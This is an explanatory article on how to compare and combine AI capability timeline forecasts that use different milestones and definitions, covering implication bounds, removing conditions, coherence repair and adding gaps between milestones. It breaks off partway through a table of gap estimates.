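# Combining AI capability forecasts that use different benchmarks and definitions

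## What AI capability forecasts predict and how their targets differ

An AI capability forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a certain level of ability, or how able it will be by a certain date. Survey organisations, forecasting platforms, research groups and AI companies publish these forecasts, and governments and investors use them to plan. The forecasts predict different things, such as a score on a programming test, the replacement of programmers at one company, or machines that could do every job. Combining them into one answer starts with knowing which question each forecaster answered.

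### A forecast as a curve

An arrival date is uncertain, so a full forecast of one takes the form of a cumulative curve, which gives for each date the probability that the event has happened by then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each drew such a curve in August. The three work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and their milestone (a defined level of AI ability whose arrival people forecast) was the Automated Coder, or AC: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Halstead's curve runs through these points:

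| By | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 | Jan 2035 | Jan 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AC has arrived | 10% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The median is the date at 50%, January 2029. The 80% interval runs from the 10% date, January 2027, to the 90% date, January 2050. Subtracting the probabilities at two dates gives the chance of arrival between them, which is 20% for the five years from January 2030. The last 10% covers everything after January 2050, including never. The curve is very lopsided, with the 10% date two years before the median and the 90% date twenty-one years after it. The median alone shows none of this. Some publishers print the middle 50% instead, from the 25% date to the 75% date, which looks more confident than an 80% interval only because it leaves out more of the probability.

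Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2011 conference poll in which 35 people were asked by what year they thought human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answer for 50% was 2050.

### Measures: scores, horizons, uplift, revenue

The narrowest target in use is a score on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a marking scheme. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting political and economic events). In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored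 33% on one quarter's set of problems, years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

A forecast of LiveCodeBench scores is easy to check, but few people care about the benchmark for its own sake. They use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that tracks a target nobody can measure directly. Because a single benchmark is a limited proxy, the research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the frontier at 161 ECI points, rising by 15 a year.

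Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent evaluator, maintains the best-known version, which uses software tasks. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate and the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of perhaps hours or days on the same kind of work.

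Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2x and guessed that AC corresponds to about 20x. A fourth measure is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Lifland and colleagues use time horizon, uplift and revenue as alternative ways to estimate when AC will arrive. But nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Uplift is hard to observe from outside a company, and revenue also depends on factors other than AI ability, such as how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

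### Milestones, and labels that cover several of them

*AI 2027* used the superhuman coder (SC), a slightly stronger milestone than AC. An SC can do all the coding that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is more capable than both. A company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI, even with the best human team in the world. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, not only AI research.

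Surveys of researchers use broader targets. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Full automation of labor (FAOL) meant that for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

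AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey round that supersedes these figures. Researchers answered in December 2024, and the report was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the HLMI median moved to 2042 and the median for all occupations to 2098. The gap between them shrank from 69 years to 56, and the survey team still has no clear explanation for it. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the team thinks staff of the frontier companies are under-represented because those companies publish less than they did. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, a long time in this field.

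HLMI is easy to misread because its definition varies between sources. Müller and Bostrom used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than performing every task. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AIs better than humans at every *cognitive* task, excluding physical work, and the participating forecasters' median date was 2030. Even a specialist review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mixes up these definitions. Its summary gives HLMI the every-task meaning, but a later chapter attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the results of the 2023 survey. The review also says that FAOL requires economic deployment, though the survey's respondents were estimating when occupations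 would become fully *automatable*.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no settled meaning, so forecasting platforms write their own definitions. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the standard question is Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It sets four conditions that a single system must meet, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges and a demonstration of robotic skill. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by 80,000 Hours, criticizes this definition as both too strict and too lax. Because robotics lags behind, an AI that does most remote office work could still fail the robotics condition. The conditions also don't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a system could meet all four without being able to do most remote work.

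The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines its target by job performance. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A footnote describes the target as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

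Company forecasts can be defined even less precisely. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* devotes much of its length to defining that phrase precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong.

The table collects the most recent forecasts for the main targets. The intervals are 80% intervals unless marked otherwise.

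| Forecaster and date | Target | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AC: leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than forgo AI for coding | Nov 2027 | Jan 2027 – Apr 2030 |
| Halstead, same update | AC | Jan 2029 | Jan 2027 – Jan 2050 |
| Lifland, same update | AC | Jan 2030 | Jun 2027 – Oct 2070 |
| AI Futures Project authors, November 2026 | SAR: company would rather keep only AI researchers than only the best human ones | "likely" during 2027 | not given |
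| Same authors, November 2026 | TED-AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | not given |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of tasks, at no more than 5x human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 – 2065 (middle 50%) |
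| Superforecasters, same panel | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | not given |
| Experts, same panel | 80% success on software tasks that take human experts 8 hours or more | 2030 | not given |
| Superforecasters, same panel | Same | 2028 | not given |
| Metaculus users, question by Anthony, October 2025 | One system meets four conditions, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and robotic skill | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028 – Jun 2045 (middle 50%) |
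| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Same | Sep 2032 | not given |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | not given |
| Same survey | FAOL: machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | not given |

The November rows come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The March reading of Metaculus comes from a saved copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI Futures Project's dates also apply only if, roughly, nobody deliberately slows development.

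### Why two medians differ

Some of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts are about different events, not because the forecasters disagree. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI. Sarma and colleagues sort events into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products and workplaces take it up, and its effects show in productivity or the labour market. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander explicitly separates these stages, giving a median of 2034 for an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of that point.

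Medians can also differ because people measured the same thing with different methods. Metaculus users expected Anthony's four conditions to be met around 2032 or 2033, while a play-money Manifold market with identical criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, showed 2036. Part of that gap may arise because the Manifold figure is an expected value, which falls after the median when the distribution has a long late tail. According to the RAND review, question framing can shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. Estimates of present-day coding uplift also depend on how it is measured. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who thought AI would help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, asked in April 2026, reported 4x. Forecasters who start from 1.2x and 4x will get different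 AC dates even if they agree about everything else.

The remaining differences between forecasts come from differences in belief. The three AI Futures Project forecasters share a definition and a model, yet Kokotajlo's 90% date is 2030 and Lifland's is 2070. Lifland moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in it and for shortages of training data, while Kokotajlo barely changed them. Using the Metaculus definition of AGI, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament reached a 25% chance only by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Some of that gap is due to timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Such disagreements can persist even when people agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected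 it later, and the two groups predicted 2025's results about equally well. They seem to disagree about what high scores will lead to.

Forecasters' beliefs also change quickly. In August 2026, the three authors' curves for AI progress all implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7x in November. That November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic from which Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x speedup, and they moved their SAR forecast into 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so the August AC medians of 2029 and 2030 in the table are probably already out of date.

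Sarma and colleagues looked at how much definitions and beliefs each contribute to disagreement about AGI dates across the field. They concluded that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. This is a judgment from a broad reading of the literature, and they don't estimate what share definitions explain, but the cases above are consistent with it. Shared definitions would make the table more orderly, but Kokotajlo and Lifland would still be forty years apart at the 90% mark.

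### Why people combine forecasts

That remaining disagreement is the reason to combine forecasts. If forecasters err in different directions, an average cancels part of the error, and no group here is reliable enough to use alone. Company leaders see the next models first but have an interest in hype. Published researchers know the technology, but in 2022 they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. Superforecasters have good records on elections and economic figures, but their accuracy may not carry over to an event without precedent. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend triangulating across many imperfect signals. Agreement between signals can also be informative. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when horizon, uplift and revenue all led to similar AC dates, although the authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views when they chose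 the inputs.

Another, practical reason is that someone with a decision to make can seldom act on thirteen rows. The 80,000 Hours review gives some weight to every expert group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts reject it. It also lists the year by which each of five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for company leaders, about 2032 for published researchers, 2027 for Metaculus, 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters and about 2029 for Samotsvety. A plain average of those years is 2032. But the company leaders had no clear definition, the researchers meant AI that could do every task, and the other three groups used the Metaculus conditions, so it is hard to say what would have a 25% chance of happening by 2032.

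## Choosing a target and checking how each definition relates to it

The first step is therefore to write down one event, chosen to suit the decision at hand and preferably before looking at anyone's dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that people planning safety and security measures should watch what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before it is widely deployed. People planning labour and education policy can track measured economic effects instead. In wargames run in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

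Suppose a labour ministry wants to know when AI could compete with most office workers. It could use this target, adapted from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel question: *by date t, a company sells an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.* People could still disagree about whether this had happened, but they would be applying the same criteria.

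### Breaking definitions into fields

The next step is to break every source definition into the same seven fields. The table does this for three definitions from the previous section and one from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting long-term risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the contest.

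| Field | Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute panel) | HLMI (AI Impacts survey) | Advanced AI (XPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Coding at the leading AI company | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task | Conversation, expert questions, interview-level programming, one Atari game |
| Level of performance | Worth more to the company than its human software engineers | Above the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Better than human workers | Reliably passes as human for two hours with hostile judges; "high competency" on questions and programming |
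| Cost and speed | No figure, but the company would weigh both | At most 5x human cost; no speed given | Cheaper than human workers | No cost limit; at most 100 hours of play to learn the game |
| Physical work | No | No | Yes | No |
| Feasible or deployed | System exists and the company can use it | System is on sale; wide use not needed | Feasible | System trained and tested |
| Public or internal | Internal is enough | Commercially available | Not stated | Publicly known |
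| Conditions assumed | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Dates assume arrival before 2100 | No major disruption to human science | None stated |

Empty or vague cells are a warning, because each respondent will have filled them in differently. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, for example, leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most". Small entries matter too. Because the panel's comparison is with professionals *of 2025*, the target doesn't get harder to reach as human workers improve with AI help.

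### Four ways a source can relate to the target

With the fields filled in, each source forecast falls into one of four cases.

The panel's experts and superforecasters forecast the same event, so their forecasts are directly comparable. Their event differs slightly from the ministry's because they forecast when most panelists would agree that such a system exists, which could be a year or more after the first sale.

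*One event implies the other.* HLMI nearly implies the ministry's target, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do 90% of office tasks at under five times the cost of human workers. The definitions leave two gaps, since the first HLMI might stay inside the company that built it, and "better than human workers" may mean better than typical ones. An analyst can accept the implication after allowing for these gaps, but should record the allowance.

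The Automated Coder and the XPT question each overlap only partly with the target. The Automated Coder covers one of the ministry's occupations, so it could arrive while AI was still poor at law or accounting. The target could also be met first, since a leading AI company might not give up its engineers for a system that beats the 90th-percentile programmer on 90% of tasks but costs five times as much. An AI could pass all four XPT tests and be unable to hold a job, or do every office job and be bad at impersonating a person.

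Some definitions are only correlated with the target. For example, a year of 15% world economic growth shares no condition with the target. AI good enough to replace office workers would make such growth more likely, but either could happen without the other. The same is true of an AI company's revenue.

Partial overlap and correlation require an estimate of the time gap or the statistical link between definitions, which later sections cover. If meeting one definition implies meeting another, a forecast for the first bounds the forecast for the second without any further estimate.

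### What an implication proves

Say that a strong event can't happen unless a weak one has happened too. Then in every possible future, the weak event arrives no later than the strong one. Every future in which the strong event has arrived by date t is therefore also a future in which the weak event has arrived by t. Adding up the probabilities of those futures gives

F_strong(t) ≤ F_weak(t) at every date t,

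where F is the cumulative curve. The strong event's median can't be earlier than the weak event's, and the same holds for the 10% and 90% dates.

A forecast for one definition can bound the probability of another even when it would be wrong to average forecasts for the two. *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030, so he should give the superhuman coder at most 60% by then. The bound doesn't determine how far below 60% his estimate should be, since 55% and 2% both satisfy it.

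Two bounds are much more useful than one. The XPT's advanced AI question lies between two Metaculus questions, which people usually call weak and strong AGI. The strong one is Anthony's, from the previous section. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the weak one's conditions: an easier Turing test, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about the world, a good score on school-leaving mathematics, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar judges the XPT's criteria stronger than the weak question's and weaker than the strong question's. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the medians were:

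| Question | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Metaculus users | 2028 |
| Advanced AI | XPT experts | 2046 |
| Advanced AI | XPT superforecasters | 2060 |
| Strong AGI | Metaculus users | 2040 |

If Metaculus users had answered the XPT question consistently, their median would have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The medians of both XPT groups are outside that range. The superforecasters' median was twenty years later than the Metaculus median for the strong question, even though the XPT question was if anything easier. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap and probably makes it look smaller than it is, so the two crowds had different beliefs.

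Hadshar's ordering is a judgment about difficulty. The strong question requires robotic skill, which the XPT question doesn't, but it leaves out the XPT question's Atari game, so a system could in principle meet all the strong conditions without having learned *Montezuma's Revenge*. The ordering would be certain only if the strong question included every condition in the XPT question. The judgment still seems safe enough here, given how much harder it is to build a capable robot than to learn an old video game.

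The bounds have since moved closer together. A Metaculus listing from after mid-May 2026 gives a median of September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the strong one. The strong question's median is nearly two years earlier than it was in March. Even without asking these users the XPT question, we can infer that their median for it should fall between those two dates.

### Removing a condition

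Two forecasts of the same event can still be incomparable if one of them assumes something the other doesn't. The general formula for removing a condition C is

P(event by t) = P(C) × P(event by t, given C) + P(not C) × P(event by t, given not C).

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts make this easy. Their condition, AGI before 2100, has an 80% chance by their own estimate. If it fails, AGI has not arrived by any earlier date, so the second half of the formula is zero. The published dates then convert as follows:

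| By | Assuming arrival before 2100 | Without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The familiar "median of 2050" assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance, so it implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between the published points puts that date around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions. Panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also expect it to come late if it does, so it would be better to multiply each panelist's two answers first and then take the median.

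With the condition removed, we can use the implication rule to check the panel's forecast against the AI Impacts survey. The surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, while the panel gave an easier target only a 40% chance by 2050. Allowing a few years for HLMI to reach the market, or for panelists to agree that AGI exists, doesn't remove the difference. The researchers expected faster progress than the panel, but they also gave a median of 2098 for full automation of labor, so it is hard to know which of their answers to believe.

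The AI Futures Project's condition, that nobody slows development down, is harder to remove. If it fails, the Automated Coder can still arrive, only later, so the second half of the formula isn't zero. The AI Futures Project also doesn't give a probability for the condition. If, for illustration, the condition has a 70% chance of holding, Halstead's 60% probability of arrival by January 2030 contributes 42 percentage points. The total would be 42% if a slowdown made arrival by that date impossible, and 60% if the slowdown came too late to affect that probability. An analyst can narrow this range only by forecasting what a slowdown would do.

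Lifland and colleagues settled on this condition only in August 2026. Before that, their supplementary materials implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. Plotting their earlier forecasts beside the August ones may therefore mix two kinds of forecast under one name.

### Repairing forecasts that contradict each other

Sometimes the source forecasts are logically inconsistent. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants for their chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which they defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous record. The median expert said 16%. The same survey asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, and the median expert said 10%. Anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so a consistent forecaster can't give the later date a lower probability. The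 gap was wider among the AI specialists, whose medians were 15% and 5%. If the same 58 experts answered both questions, at least some of them contradicted themselves, because the median can't be lower for 2100 unless someone's own forecast is.

Osherson and Vardi proposed a general repair in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). They look for the consistent set of probabilities that is closest to the one people gave. If the stated probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, the repaired ones are the p₁, p₂ and so on that minimise

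(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …

among all sets that obey the rules. For 16% and 10%, the rule is that the first can't exceed the second, and the closest pair that obeys it is 13% and 13%.

The repair comes with a guarantee. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, use the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Moving to the nearest consistent set never worsens the total score, whatever happens. In the growth example there are three possible outcomes:

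| Outcome | Score with 16% and 10% | Score with 13% and 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by 2070 | 1.5156 | 1.5138 |
| Growth between 2070 and 2100 | 0.8356 | 0.7738 |
| No such growth by 2100 | 0.0356 | 0.0338 |

The repaired forecast wins each time, though in two of the three rows by almost nothing.

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts, about stocks, economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution. Each set had between 17 and 47 participants, and each person judged 34 events, many of them combinations such as "A and B". On the stock data, the average Brier score was 0.309 for the raw forecasts, 0.286 after ordinary averaging and 0.245 after repairing the whole panel's forecasts together. The repair beat ordinary averaging on all five sets. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the raw stock forecasts were worse than that and the repaired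 ones barely better. A second measure was how much higher people's probabilities were for true events than for false ones. On this measure, repairing the panel's forecasts together wasn't consistently better than repairing each person's separately.

The method also works when people have answered different questions, as is normal with AI forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, from the same line of research, points out that ordinary averaging needs every expert to be consistent and to answer every question. If some experts skip questions, the average can be inconsistent even when each expert is consistent. In an example from Predd and colleagues, Alice gives event A 75% and event B 20%, Bob gives A 60% and "A and B" 40%, and Chris gives both B and "A and B" 0%. Each person's forecasts are consistent, but the averages are 10% for B and 20% for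 "A and B", which can't be more likely than B. The repair moves both to 15%.

The group forecast, however, depends on which probabilities people happened to report, as Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*. To put his numbers in terms of timelines, suppose one forecaster gives 10% to arrival before 2030, 40% to 2030–2050 and 50% to later or never. Another gives 20% and 60% to the first two periods and doesn't mention the third, though her answers imply 20% for it. If the analyst leaves that cell blank, the group forecast for "later or never" is 42.5% after the probabilities are repaired to sum to 100%. If the analyst fills in the 20%, it drops to 35%, though neither forecaster has changed their mind. Pettigrew recommends filling in everything that people's stated probabilities imply before pooling them. Where several values would fit,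 he chooses the least opinionated, which usually means spreading the leftover probability evenly.

The result can also depend on whether contradictory forecasts are repaired before or after averaging. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) discusses this problem. Suppose one forecaster says 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and another says 10% and 30%. Averaging first gives 13% and 20%, which needs no repair. Repairing the first forecast to 13% for both dates and then averaging gives 11.5% and 21.5%. The difference is small here, but averaging first also hides the first forecaster's contradiction, so it makes sense to check individual forecasts before pooling them.

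These repairs make forecasts consistent, but the results can still be wrong by decades, and they don't show what the forecasters meant. The repaired 13% and 13% imply no chance that explosive growth begins between 2070 and 2100, which presumably none of the experts believed. More likely, some of them misread a question or answered carelessly, and asking them again would be better than any formula. The repair also needs a logical rule to enforce, such as "the superhuman coder implies the Automated Coder", so it can't be used when two definitions merely overlap.

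### When to leave forecasts separate

Forecasts should stay separate when they concern different events and nobody has a defensible estimate of how those events are linked, or when one forecast rests on a condition whose probability and effect are unknown. They should also stay separate when the differences between them are what the reader needs to know. The XPT superforecasters are a good example of the last case:

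| Event | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| AI passes the four "advanced AI" tests | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI fully substitutes for human labour, or transforms the world as much as that would | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year exceeds 115% of its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 |

The last two rows come from the survey after the tournament, which had more respondents and no accuracy incentives, but Hadshar found that the superforecasters who answered it had also put advanced AI at 2060. Averaging the first, third and fourth rows for 2070 would give at least 22%, but that figure would not be the probability of any one event. Read separately, the rows show that these forecasters expected AI to pass demanding tests long before it could replace workers, and thought explosive growth unlikely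 even then. A ministry planning for office workers would want the third row, and could reasonably average it with other people's answers to the same question.

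## Shifting a forecast from one milestone to another

When two definitions only partly overlap, or one event is simply harder than the other, an analyst can carry a forecast across by estimating how much time separates them. In any one possible future,

T_target = T_source + gap,

where T_source is the date of the milestone somebody forecast, T_target is the date of the one the analyst wants, and the gap is the time between them. The gap is negative in futures where the target comes first. Median adjustment applies this formula to medians alone: take the published median and add a typical gap. It is quick, and it can be wrong by years.

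### Adding a fixed number of years

The simplest method is to add a fixed number of years. Lifland did this in April 2025, adding one year to his 2030 median for the superhuman coder (SC) to get 2031 for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). A fixed shift moves every point on the curve by the same amount, so the 80% interval keeps its width, although uncertainty about the gap between the milestones ought to widen it.

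The right shift can change within months. By January 2026, Lifland's median for the slightly weaker Automated Coder (AC) was around 2032, and his TED-AI median was January 2035. The AI Futures Project's model put the two medians three years further apart, but Lifland moved the model's AC median a year and a half later and its TED-AI median a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's progress after AC was too slow because it left out automated hardware research and the automation of the wider economy. Anyone still adding one year to his coding forecasts would have put TED-AI more than a year earlier than he did.

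Over short periods, assuming a fixed gap between milestones can work well. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AC medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Their TED-AI medians moved by about the same amount, so adding the old gap to the new AC medians would have given roughly the right TED-AI dates.

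Some forecasts don't include a median to shift. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance of HLMI by the same year. The AI Futures Project later interpreted these as medians of "something like" 2070 and 2050. It added no gap between parity and TED-AI because Kokotajlo had understood parity as something like TED-AI, although the parity question could have been settled before TED-AI arrived.

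One point on a cumulative curve doesn't determine its median, so an analyst who has only the 30% point must assume a shape for the rest of the curve to estimate the 50% point. The table uses three shapes, two of which are lognormal distributions. Forecasters often use lognormals for waiting times because they rule out negative values and allow very long ones.

| Assumed shape | Median if 30% by 2040, from 2018 | Median if 40% by 2040, from 2020 |
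|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with the 90% date twice as far away as the median | 2047 | 2043 |
| Same chance every year | 2061 | 2047 |
| Lognormal, with the 90% date ten times as far away as the median | 2074 | 2052 |
| AI Futures Project's reading | 2070 | 2050 |

The 2018 statement is consistent with medians 27 years apart, while the 2020 statement is consistent with medians only nine years apart, because its 40% probability is closer to 50%. The AI Futures Project's readings are reasonable if Kokotajlo's uncertainty was very wide, but the 2070 figure depends mostly on an assumption about the part of the probability curve he never described.

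### Why medians don't add

Even with a good source median and a good median gap, adding them can give the wrong answer. Suppose the source milestone is 1, 2 or 9 years away, with equal chances, and the gap after it is also 1, 2 or 9 years, with equal chances. Both medians are 2, so median adjustment puts the target 4 years away. The possible totals are:

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
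| **Source in 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **Source in 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| **Source in 9 years** | 10 | 11 | 18 |

If the source date and the gap are independent, all nine totals are equally likely. In order, they are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median target date is 10 years away, six years later than the sum of the medians. A long delay at either stage makes the total at least 10 years, and the chance of at least one long delay is 5 in 9.

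If a short wait for the source always comes with a short gap, and a long wait with a long gap, only the outcomes on the table's diagonal are possible. Their totals are 2, 4 and 18, so the median is 4, and median adjustment is exactly right. Adding the two 10% points, or the two 90% points, would also be right, because each percentile of the total is the sum of the matching percentiles of the wait and the gap.

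Adding medians treats the source date and the gap as perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation also raises the chance of an 18-year wait to 1 in 3, from 1 in 9 under independence. With long-tailed delays like these, correlation makes the median earlier and the worst case more likely. Averages can be added whatever the correlation, so two stages that average 4 years each give a total that averages 8, but that average doesn't help someone who needs the 50% date.

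Whether AI milestones behave this way is an open question. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrival tends to go with fast progress afterwards, because some of the same parameters govern both. In 17% of all simulations, and 35% of those that reach SC in 2027, AI research ability accelerates after full automation at least as sharply as it did in the *AI 2027* takeoff model. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast progress go together. He argues that if AC takes a long time to arrive, huge amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the next stage could go extremely fast. That would make the correlation between the wait and the gap negative. In the example, pairing the longest wait with the shortest gap gives totals of 10, 4 and 10, with a median of 10.

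Sampling avoids this problem. The forecaster simulates thousands of futures, draws a source date and a gap for each, adds them, and takes the median of the totals. The draws have to reflect any correlation the forecaster expects between the date and the gap. Halstead used a similar method for the AI Futures Project in August 2026 to get from AC to TED-AI. He started with the model's simulated gaps and, to allow for automated hardware research, capped each at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability. A simulation with AC in 2030 and an eight-year gap could therefore put TED-AI in 2032, 2035 or 2038. With 25% probability, he also imposed a minimum gap of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that might be missing from the model. He then reweighted whole simulations to match his own AC forecast, which kept each AC date paired with its gap.

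### Seven gaps in a row

The most detailed attempt to build a forecast out of gaps is the "benchmarks and gaps" model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates. Kokotajlo named the argument behind the model as his main reason for moving his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025.

The chain begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, such as speeding up training code. Human experts had up to eight hours per task. The forecasters used five of the seven tasks and set "saturation" at an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could score. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland widened this to an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August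 2025 to November 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still far from an SC. The forecasters listed seven things it would lack and defined a milestone for each. They made each milestone strictly harder than the one before so that no gap between milestones could be negative. They then estimated each gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
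|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects at 80% reliability, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
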